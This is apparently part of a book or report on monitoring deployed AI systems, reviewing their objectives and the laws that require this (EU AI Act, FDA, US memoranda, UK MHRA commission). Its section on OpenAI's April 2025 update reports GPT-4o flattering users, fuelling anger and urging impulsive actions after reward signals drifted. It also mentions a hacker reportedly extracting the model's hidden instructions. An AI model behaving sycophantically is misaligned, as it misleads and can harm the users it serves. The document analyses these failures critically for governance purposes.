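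Automatic triggers suit actions that are quick and easy to reverse. Regulators also authorise some changes to medical software in advance. For objectives, a trigger should start a review but not determine its result, because people cannot decide what to aim for from measurements alone. The hospital might commit to a review if health and the spending indicator move in opposite directions for two quarters, if a court rules against the programme, or if an assumption in the original proposal proves false.

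Objectives also need regular review dates, in case nothing triggers a review. For many systems, a weekly achievement check and a yearly objective review would be a reasonable start. Evidence about the objective usually arrives more slowly, since it depends on what eventually happens to people. Achievement checks also need a stable objective. The CUSUM in the earlier example takes about 13 weeks to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%. If managers redefined an error every month, the sum would restart from zero each time and seldom reach the alarm threshold. Frequent reviews also give people more chances to argue for an easier objective.

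### Keeping the record comparable

A new objective usually needs a new indicator, and figures from the old and new indicators can't be compared directly. Suppose the shop with the delivery chatbot has been tracking the share of chats that end without the customer asking for a human, which is 80%. It then switches to the share of customers who don't come back with the same problem within a week, which is 65%. A chart that joins the two figures shows a 15-point drop, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

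The shop can avoid this by recording both measures for a while:

| | January | March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chats that end without a request for a human | 80% | 84% |
| Customers who don't come back with the same problem | 65% | 61% |

The chatbot was finishing more chats on its own but solving fewer problems, which is a good reason to change the measure. The overlap also shows that converting one measure into the other is risky. A manager who assumed a constant 15-point gap would have estimated 69% for March, eight points too high. If the shop has kept its chat logs, it can instead calculate the new measure for earlier years.

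Running the old and new measures together costs money, but the overlap should last long enough to include any seasonal pattern. It may be worth recording the old measure occasionally after that, because people have less reason to distort it once their bonuses no longer depend on it.

Johnson and Pine recommend that every programme keep a "living decision record", which managers update each cycle with the objectives, monitoring methods, actions, outcomes and reasons for any change. They see it as the main protection against losing this knowledge when staff leave. CarCorp could have used such a record to see how it had ended up predicting credit scores.

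### Retiring a system

Switching off a system does not undo its decisions. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that the system's scores may remain in databases, staff may keep using its categories, and people who used to make the decisions may have lost the skill. Frimpong proposes a checklist that includes preserving the record of decisions, reviewing what went wrong, letting people contest their treatment, compensating them, and naming someone who remains responsible.

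The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, and treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In 2021, after the algorithm was gone, government reports indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The case is strong evidence that harm outlasts a system, but weaker evidence on whether old scores and habits keep influencing new decisions.

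Frimpong's other case is a tool Amazon developed to give job applicants one to five stars, which learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project, but Frimpong acknowledges that no independently verified account shows whether the tool changed how Amazon's recruiters judged people afterwards. An organisation could check for such an effect by comparing decisions from before, during and after a system's use, provided that it keeps the records.

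Retiring a system can also harm people it was helping. The organisation therefore needs to replace any useful part of the service, and should keep measuring outcomes for a time after the system is gone.

### Adaptive management

Ecologists have spent decades developing a cycle of this kind, called *adaptive management*. Managers of a forest or fishery have to act before they understand it fully, so they choose actions partly to learn from the results. *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management* (Williams and Brown, 2018) describes a regular cycle of deciding, monitoring and adjusting, which managers occasionally interrupt to reconsider the objectives, the possible actions and who should take part.

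Duck hunting in the United States is the best-known example. Each year since 1995, the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used this approach to set the hunting rules. It considers the number of ducks, the number of wetlands on the prairies, and the predictions of four models. The models differ in whether they assume that hunting increases total duck deaths or mostly kills ducks that would have died anyway, and in how much they assume breeding falls when ducks are crowded.

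Each model has a weight that represents how much confidence the managers place in it. After the next count of ducks, they update the weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the count according to that model

If two models start with equal weights and the year's count is three times as likely under one as under the other, the weights become 75% and 25%. A second such year makes them 90% and 10%. According to *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (2011), the programme's weights moved towards the view that hunting adds to deaths, and its policy became more cautious than in the early years.

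That is single-loop learning, because the objective was still to maximise the number of ducks that hunters could shoot over the long term. Managers later recognised that this was a poor proxy for what hunters wanted: to take part in hunting and enjoy it. Johnson and Pine count this as double-loop learning, but note that different authorities still run the hunting and habitat programmes, although a 2012 plan called for combining them.

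Williams and Brown describe a method that also assigns weights to competing objectives and updates them from monitoring data. The method assumes a statistical link between which model is right and which objective is right. Without that assumption, a count of ducks can't show whether people should care more about the size of the harvest or about hunters' enjoyment. More simply, they suggest listing several possible objectives at the start, so that people are ready to reconsider them.

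The duck programme is unusual. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) considered more than 100 attempts at adaptive management and judged most of them failures because nobody ran the planned experiment. Walters mainly blamed too little money for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to do the hard work of leading a programme.

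In *Adaptive management of biological systems*, Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) found 1,336 articles on adaptive management, of which only 61 claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, of which only 27 had published quantitative results and only 13 compared results with a model of how the ecosystem worked. Thirteen out of 54 is a fairer success rate than 13 out of 1,336, since most of the articles never set out to report a project, but it is still low. Agencies may also do good work without publishing it. The 13 projects varied greatly in how much of the method they applied, and the count doesn't show whether wildlife benefited.

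Most of the difficulties with adaptive management seem to come from people and institutions. Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues counted the obstacles mentioned in 65 papers on wildlife (*Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*). Of the obstacles with empirical support, 73% concerned the management process, such as unclear goals and untrained staff, 14% concerned laws and institutions, and 13% concerned the ecosystem. These are counts of mentions, so they don't show which obstacles did the most damage.

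A company that runs software has some advantages over a duck manager. It can compare two versions in a week, repeat the comparison many times and restore the old version if the new one is worse. But it can be just as short of money for monitoring, and its managers can be just as reluctant to admit that they aren't sure.

### A control system for AI

*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes governing AI the way engineers control a machine. The controlled system includes the software and the people and institutions that use it. An organisation translates its values into measurements with limits, monitors them, and intervenes when one crosses its limit. An example scorecard requires fairness drift of at most 0.05, an "autonomy" score of at least 0.80, explanations that users rate at least 4 out of 5, and no increase in mental effort.

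When a measurement breaches its limit, the organisation looks for the smallest intervention that would bring it back:

minimise the cost of the change, subject to the next state being within the limits

Possible changes include sending more cases to a human, limiting how often people can use the system, and restoring an earlier version. Quick safeguards operate continuously, while a governance board makes slower decisions about the limits themselves. In Basir's example of a hospital triage system, one group's results get worse while staff rely more on automation. The board restores part of the earlier model, tightens the rule for automatic recommendations and orders retraining.

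Separating quick safeguards from slow decisions about values is sensible, but Basir leaves implementing and evaluating the framework to future work. The three case studies describe how it would apply to hospital triage, cooperating self-driving vehicles and public benefits. Basir also doesn't guarantee that the controls would keep a system within its limits. There is separate evidence for some components, such as tracking error rates by group, but it doesn't show that the whole framework works.

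A trial would also need to address two problems with the mathematics. Finding the smallest sufficient intervention requires estimating what each intervention would do, which is difficult. And because the rule favours small changes, an organisation might keep repairing the system when it ought to question the objective.

Basir defines autonomy in two ways. The first is 1 minus the share of users' actions that the system forces or makes irreversible. The second is 1 minus the share of decisions that the system makes without human review or a chance to contest them. A system that forces no actions and makes none irreversible, but makes 300 of 1,000 decisions without review or a chance to contest them, scores 1.0 by the first definition and 0.70 by the second. Whether it passes the 0.80 limit depends on which definition the board uses.

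Finally, the formula for updating the limits only adds new or revised ones to the old set. If the formula is taken literally, the board could tighten a limit but never relax or remove one, because the old limit would still apply. That would stop the board from loosening limits for convenience, but also from correcting mistaken ones. The formula is probably a simplification, since Basir elsewhere has the board recalibrate thresholds.

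### Keeping a bad objective

Argyris thought that organisations often keep bad objectives because questioning them is embarrassing. He used the term *defensive routines* for actions, policies or practices that protect people from embarrassment or threat and also stop them from discovering its causes (quoted in Oeij, 2016). For example, a manager might leave a failed target off the agenda to spare a colleague, and then nobody mentions that it was left off.

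Monitoring teams can have the same habits. Argyris (1982) observed that quality-control units soon develop quality problems of their own, and hide them because such problems would make it hard to justify the units' authority over others. An organisation therefore can't solve the problem just by adding another layer of monitors.

Much of Argyris's evidence came from watching people in organisations he advised. In his 1991 article, he described management consultants who discussed improvement eagerly until the conversation turned to their own performance, and then blamed their managers and clients. These observations show that defensive behaviour exists, but not how often it keeps an objective from being changed. Yang's thesis, *Out of control*, states that the theory linking defensive routines to failures of organisational learning "lacks consistent empirical evidence", a gap the thesis set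 out to help fill. Robodebt is better documented than most of Argyris's cases because a public inquiry examined how officials handled the warnings.

Bad objectives can survive because of past success as well as embarrassment. Argyris and Schon point out in *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?* that success can keep a company doing what used to work, and they give General Motors and IBM as examples. These examples were chosen with hindsight, and other companies have done well by keeping a strategy through a bad period.

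The law can be slow to change as well. Barnacle geese in Europe went from threatened to extremely numerous in three to four decades. Their protection had clearly succeeded, but Månsson and colleagues report that the law still prevented managers from changing the objective to reducing the population, even though people could hunt much rarer species.

### Lowering a good objective

The opposite mistake is to lower a good objective because the results are poor, which systems theorists call *eroding goals*. Suppose a benefits office aims to answer 95% of appeals within 30 days but manages only 90%. Its managers decide that 95% was unrealistic and make 90% the new goal. If staff relax a little and again finish five points short, the next goal is 85%. After four such changes the goal is 75%, although the office has reported a shortfall of only five points each year.

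This decline continues only if performance falls along with the goal. If the office keeps answering 90% of appeals on time, the decline stops after one change, and 90% may have been the realistic goal. But if managers lower the goal after every bad year and never raise it after a good one, chance variation in performance is enough to lower it over time.

A monitoring baseline can also drift. If operators accept a drop of up to two percentage points in accuracy and compare each version of a model only with the one before, accuracy could fall ten points over five updates without an alarm. Comparing every version with the original as well would prevent this.

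### Telling an honest revision from a convenient one

A struggling organisation may have a good reason to change its objective, so poor results alone don't make a revision dishonest. Several checks can help to distinguish the two:

- **When did people record the reason?** A reason written down before the results were known can't be an excuse for them. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance so that they can't later choose whichever one looks best.
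- **Who approved the change?** The approver should not gain from an easier objective, and should see the evidence directly, as the ministers who approved Robodebt did not.
- **Would the same argument have applied if the results had been good?** If not, the results are probably the real reason.
- **How do past results look under the new objective?** The organisation should publish them under both. If revisions were equally likely to make its record look better or worse, five in a row that made it look better would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.
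- **Does independent evidence connect the new objective more closely to the purpose?** Being easier to meet is not such evidence.

Alligator management in Florida passes the check about good results, because managers changed the objective after meeting it, not to excuse a failure. Williams and Brown report that managers originally aimed to avoid a decline in the population. As alligators multiplied and people complained about them, the managers switched to keeping numbers within 25% of their 1980s level.

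An honest revision can still fail the timing check, because nobody can record an unforeseen reason in advance. If a court unexpectedly finds a scheme unlawful, the organisation has to change it anyway. In such cases it should rely more on an independent approver and on publishing results under both the old and the new objectives.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI made most of these decisions within a few days in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to ChatGPT. It described the episode in two public accounts. The update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

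OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which rate answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the user signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. This happens whenever the user signal has more than about 43% of the weight. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that removed each change in turn.

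OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, but its standard evaluations didn't specifically test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update used as a reward. Because the trial and the reward shared a weakness, their agreement was poor evidence that the update was good.

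Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against the favourable figures, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The response after release was much better:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
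| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | Released the update to users |
| Saturday 26 to Sunday 27 | Monitored use and feedback, and concluded that the behaviour was not acceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The company had a working earlier version to go back to, so it was able to limit the harm before it fully understood the cause.

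OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from those the company wanted. The written objective was sound on this point, but the reward signals had become a poor proxy for it. OpenAI therefore needed to change the training and the tests, but could leave the Model Spec as it was.

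OpenAI also found a reason to reconsider its objective. It had seen people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. It said it would now treat such use with great care. A change in how people use a product is a good reason to review its objective, and a regular review might have revealed this change before the update.

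The company now also treats behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgement even when user trials look good, and planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers.

The new rule settles in advance what happens when testers' judgment conflicts with the figures, but it will sometimes delay good updates. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. Only about 23% of the updates that make them uneasy are bad. Unease is therefore a good reason to hold an update and test it further, but not to abandon it.

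In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This remedy should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it could also reward a system for changing what people want, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

### Recording changes to intended behaviour

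AI developers that publish statements of intended behaviour record their revisions in different ways. OpenAI releases the Model Spec in dated versions with a public history of changes, so readers can compare the wording line by line. Anthropic published a list of principles for its Claude models in 2023, which it called a constitution, and in January 2026 replaced it with a much longer document that explains the reasoning behind its guidance. A good record would include both a line-by-line history, which helps readers notice when a rule has become weaker, and an explanation, which helps them judge whether the change was justified. It would also include the evidence that prompted each change and who approved it.

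Even a perfect record of the published statement would not have shown the cause of the April 2025 problem, because OpenAI changed the reward signals without changing the rule against sycophancy. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and it admitted that its release notes included too little about the changes. Some of the information came from outsiders. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the rollback and compared them. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations. To tell whether an objective has changed in practice, outsiders would also need to know when a developer adds a reward signal or changes the weight of an existing one.

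## What laws and regulators require

Organisations don't always check whether a system works, or whether its objective is right, unless they are required to. Most of the rules that regulators have written for AI in use require checks on whether a system meets its objective. Few require a review of the objective itself, and those that do tend to assign it to a regulator or legislature rather than to the organisation that chose the objective.

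### Continuous compliance in the EU

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the resulting text. Many of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for uses listed in an annex, such as choosing job applicants, scoring credit and deciding who gets public benefits.

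Article 72 requires the *provider*, the company or public body that supplies a system under its own name, to monitor it throughout its lifetime. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance, including data from *deployers*, the organisations that use it. It must use this data to evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with the Act's requirements, which address risks such as bias, inaccuracy and weak security. The monitoring can be proportionate to the risk. Police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data, so providers may learn less about the systems police use, including some that affect people most seriously.

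This is mainly a check on whether a system meets its objectives. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. An intended purpose in this legal sense can therefore be no more than an objective.

If the provider of the hospital algorithm had described it as a forecast of medical spending, its performance would have meant the accuracy of that forecast, which was good. If the provider had described it as a way to find patients who need extra care, the provider would have had to check whether the algorithm found those patients. Sales materials count as part of the description, so a company that advertises better care would find it harder to defend its product later as only a cost model. The requirements on bias might have exposed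 the racial gap under either description.

If a provider changes a system's intended purpose after its first assessment, the Act treats this as a "substantial modification". This makes it harder to change an objective quietly, but it may also discourage providers from correcting a bad one, since retraining the model to pursue the same objective could involve less paperwork.

The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Union says this lets providers design monitoring that suits their organisation. However, regulators may find it harder to compare plans, and a provider can choose indicators that make its product look good.

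### What already applies

The amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the necessary authorities.

Articles 72 and 73, which set out the duties to monitor systems and report incidents, have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Article 113 makes the whole Act apply from that date, apart from a list of exceptions, and neither article is on the list. Both articles concern only high-risk systems, but the postponed provisions include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk and the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor against.

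Under Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the postponed dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts nearly every system now in use from Articles 72 and 73 as well, so those two articles would bind almost nobody until December 2027. One could also read the article as exempting older systems only from the postponed requirements, in which case providers already have to monitor their systems and report serious incidents.

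Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, records both articles as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. That fits the second reading, but a database entry doesn't settle the legal question. A cautious provider would report serious incidents and start collecting performance data now, even though it can't evaluate compliance with requirements that don't yet apply.

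The exemption for older systems will matter long after 2027, because a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from rules that apply to an identical tool first sold in January 2028. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

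A design change is a poor trigger for monitoring because systems also get worse when nobody changes them, as one of the hospital models that Kopanitsa followed did. The exemption also gives providers a reason to delay improving old products, since the full set of duties would apply after a significant improvement.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. They must do so immediately after establishing that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The Act also sets outer limits, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

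| Incident | Latest time for the report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before any investigation that could obscure the cause by altering the system. An operator who wants to quickly restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025, should therefore keep an intact copy of the faulty one.

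The "reasonable likelihood" standard is sensible because a provider that had to prove causation before reporting might never report anything. If a patient dies after a triage tool ranks them as low risk, for example, nobody can observe what would have happened under a different ranking.

Incident reports mostly show that a system has malfunctioned. The category for fundamental rights also covers systems that do exactly what their developers intended, since these can still discriminate unlawfully. But the reporting deadline starts to run only when somebody notices the problem. Researchers found the hospital algorithm's bias only by comparing thousands of records, and no single patient's case would have exposed it.

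Medical devices have their own reporting rules, so for them the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) listed early detection of risks and quick action among the aims of Article 73. The final guidance on the article was due in August 2025, but it had still not been published when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reviewed progress after the amendment.

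### Systems that comply and still do harm

Article 82 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a review of an individual system's objectives. A national authority that has good reason to think a system is risky first evaluates whether it complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority gives the operator at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If a high-risk system complies but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority must order the operator to remove the risk. The European Commission then decides whether the order was justified.

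The article allows for a product that meets its specification and is still harmful, much as engineers accept that a product can pass verification and fail validation. An authority could use the article against an algorithm that predicted spending accurately but passed over sicker patients, without having to find an error in the forecasts.

However, the authority needs a reason to investigate. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act complain. A person harmed by a system that complies with the Act doesn't have those grounds, although an authority could presumably still act on what that person reports. Robodebt's victims had a similar difficulty if they wanted to object to the scheme itself rather than the calculation of their debt.

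Article 82 also covers only risks. If a school buys tutoring software that is harmless but fails to teach students anything, an authority would probably have no basis for intervening.

Robodebt might have fallen outside the Act. The annex covers AI that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, but the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs. Robodebt divided a person's annual wages by 26, which probably doesn't count as inference. A government that used machine learning to find debts would therefore face more scrutiny under the Act than one that used a crude formula, even if the formula did more damage.

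### Reviewing the Act itself

Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to review the Act itself on a fixed schedule. Once a year, the Commission must assess whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. It must evaluate other parts of the Act, including how well supervision works, by 2 August 2028, and report on the Act more generally by 2 August 2029. It must then repeat both reviews every four years. If necessary, the Commission must propose amendments that take account of new technology and of AI's effects on health, safety and fundamental rights.

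The Commission published its first annual review on 22 May 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission found no immediate need to change the list of high-risk uses and thought it too early to assess the existing prohibitions, which had applied for 15 months. It identified a possible gap concerning AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The July amendment filled this gap with a new prohibition, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

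The prohibition covers systems intended to produce such material. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, unless the provider has taken reasonable measures to prevent this and to correct observed or reported misuse. Providers of general image generators must therefore keep monitoring how people use them.

In this case, legislators decided that a purpose is wrong. An app that makes fake nude pictures of real people may work perfectly, so measuring its performance would not reveal the problem.

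The timing is weaker evidence that annual reviews discover such gaps. Parliament and the Council reached their provisional agreement on the amendment on 7 May, 15 days before the review came out, according to Digital Policy Alert. Legislators probably already knew about the problem, since these "nudification" apps had become widespread. The amendment took about eight months from proposal to publication, which at least shows that the EU can revise its rules quickly when enough people want it to.

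### The United States

American rules are spread across several agencies and agreements. A medical device manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise some changes in advance by submitting a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

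For example, a plan might let a company retrain its stroke-detection tool whenever new scans become available, provided the new version finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test cases. This makes the tool easier to repair, but it doesn't let the company change the tool's objective, because changes must stay within the device's intended use. The company would need another FDA review to turn the tool into one that predicts which patients will recover.

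This is a good way to divide the work, as long as the test cases remain representative. If the hospital's patients change and the test set doesn't, every version could pass while performance in practice declines.

In December 2026 the FDA also contracted ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, to track AI devices in hospitals. The programme's usefulness will depend on what it records. Reports of faults would help check whether devices meet their objectives. Records of patient outcomes could also show whether a device that works as designed helps patients, which researchers had seldom tested for the 1,357 devices reviewed earlier.

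In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test a system before using it, monitor it for poor performance and adverse effects, and give people a way to appeal. They also had to write an impact assessment that stated the system's intended purpose and expected benefit, and plan when to reassess it.

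A written statement of expected benefit lets later reviewers compare the results with what was expected. In Robodebt, that comparison would have shown how far the savings fell short of the budgeted amount. But the agency that wants the system also writes the assessment, and its chief AI officer can waive some of the required practices. The right to appeal helps the individual, but the agency learns from appeals only if somebody looks for patterns in them.

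A US defence department toolkit on responsible AI has users check whether the task specification remains valid once a system is in use. Few official documents address so directly whether a system's objectives are still right. For example, a model might identify vehicles in drone pictures as accurately as ever, but commanders may now need to know which vehicles carry civilians. The toolkit is guidance, so its effect depends on whether anyone with authority wants to know the result of the check.

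The White House has relied on voluntary commitments from the largest AI developers. In September 2026 companies signed an accord with President Trump on what his administration calls "super intelligence". Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

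The auditors may therefore start a month before they have common standards to audit against. An audit of internal controls also tends to check whether a company follows its own procedures. It would be a review of objectives only if the standards required auditors to examine what those procedures are meant to achieve.

### The UK commission on AI in healthcare

In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, set up an independent commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. They have no legal force, and MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says the government will respond separately.

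The commission thinks that most current rules suit products that change little, so that one thorough assessment is enough, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. AI products change quickly and can perform differently from one hospital to another. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes four main recommendations:

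- The MHRA should authorise new models in stages. They would start under close supervision, like learner drivers, and get fuller authorisation after demonstrating that they are safe and perform well in practice.
- AI devices should be subject to continuous monitoring throughout their working lives.
- The public should be able to look up safety information about a particular device, including any harmful incidents.
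- The MHRA should have stronger enforcement powers.

Staged authorisation gives a manufacturer that wants full authorisation a strong reason to collect good data. Under ordinary monitoring, the device is already on the market, and the manufacturer may prefer not to know how well it works. Stages could also make it easier to run randomised comparisons, which are hard to arrange once every hospital has the product. But a company whose sales depend on the results might choose the easiest hospitals for the supervised period, so the regulator should have a say in where it takes place.

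These are mostly achievement checks, because "safe" and "performs well" depend on what a device is supposed to do. The commission's chair, Alastair Denniston, set a higher standard when he said that these technologies need to show benefits to patients, staff and the wider NHS. A tool that writes accurate notes but leaves doctors with no more time for patients would not meet that standard. Whether regulators apply it will depend on how the government turns the recommendations into rules.

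The commission also asked the public what the rules should aim for. Researchers held workshops with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants gave accuracy the highest priority and thought AI should not result in worse care for any group. These aims can conflict because a tool that is more accurate on average can be less accurate for some patients. A regulator that adopted both would need to track errors by group and decide how large a gap to tolerate.

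In a separate call for evidence, 73% of the 761 respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls often want change, so the figure is weak evidence of general opinion.

The MHRA has also been considering change plans like the FDA's. Its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* covers a workshop on these plans. One of the cases, a tool for rare diseases called Eye2Gene, includes possible changes to intended use. Advance approval is hardest to justify for such changes, because a new use may need evidence that nobody could have specified beforehand.

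### Should the duties be stronger?

The best argument for stronger duties is that the people who pay for monitoring are often not the people who suffer without it. A company that measures how its product affects patients' outcomes risks an embarrassing result, and it can keep selling the product without measuring them. Voluntary monitoring has left large gaps. Most of the AI healthcare tools in a review cited by Dolin and colleagues had no plan for monitoring after deployment.

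Monitoring also takes skilled people away from other work. Suppose a hospital has 20 AI systems and doctors check 100 cases a week for each, at ten minutes a case. That takes about 333 hours a week, or nearly nine full-time doctors. Checking 20 cases a week for each system would take fewer than two doctors, but in the earlier example, detecting a rise in errors then took about 13 weeks instead of under three. A law that required the faster detection for every system would probably do patients more harm than good. Requiring it for a few systems that make dangerous mistakes could easily be worthwhile.

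Regulators have limited capacity too. EU member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise AI. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had definitely notified the European Commission of their main point of contact. Three more countries' notifications were awaiting final national decisions. In Britain, Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the British commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

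More reports won't help if regulators don't act on the patterns in them, as seems to have happened with complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. More money would help. The amended AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office recover enforcement costs from the companies it supervises when they break the rules, but not the cost of investigating companies that turn out to have complied, so it still needs a budget for investigations.

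A law can require companies and elected governments to review their systems' objectives without letting regulators choose those objectives. It could require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to state each year what each system is for, which proxy it uses and why, and how it did on at least one measure that its developers did not train it on. For the hospital algorithm, the last requirement would have meant comparing risk scores with patients' diagnoses, using records that hospitals already had.

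Some organisations would fill in such a statement with stock phrases. Inspectors could deter this by asking for the data behind a few statements chosen at random. The duty would take little work compared with running a trial or checking 100 cases a week. It would be most useful for systems that people can't avoid, such as those that allocate benefits or hospital care. The Commission could include these points in its template for monitoring plans, but would need new legislation to make them compulsory.

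### The provisions and the two questions

| Provision | Who has to act | Is the system meeting its objective? | Is the objective or purpose still right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | Yes, by checking compliance throughout the system's life | Only as far as the provider's stated purpose and the Act's requirements reach |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Yes, after serious incidents | Sometimes, when an incident breaches fundamental rights |
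| EU AI Act, Article 82 | National authority | It checks compliance first | Partly, if a compliant system is still a risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | European Commission | Not for individual systems | Yes, for the Act's own rules |
| FDA change plans | Manufacturer | Yes, when it makes a planned change | No, because the intended use has to stay the same |
| FDA contract with ECRI | ECRI | Probably | Only if it follows what happens to patients |
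| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Yes, for high-impact AI | Partly, by stating a purpose and expected benefit and reassessing them |
| US defence toolkit (guidance) | Teams that use it | Yes | Yes, for the task specification |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies and their auditors | Probably, for internal controls | Depends on standards due in January 2027 |
| UK commission (recommendations) | MHRA and manufacturers | Yes, in stages and then continuously | Only if regulators require evidence of benefit |

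## Why general-purpose AI is hard to monitor

Laws on monitoring often refer to a system's intended purpose or use, which suits software with one job. The hospital algorithm ranked patients for a care programme, so researchers could check its rankings against the patients' health. A *general-purpose* model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, may write code for one user, play a wizard for another and advise a third about a divorce, so its developer has no single objective to check or review.

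Developers publish statements of how their models should behave, but a rule against flattery, for example, doesn't specify what a particular user is trying to achieve. The right behaviour also varies with the use. Playing along may be appropriate when a user claims to be a wizard, but it may feed a delusion when a user claims that the neighbours are poisoning him.

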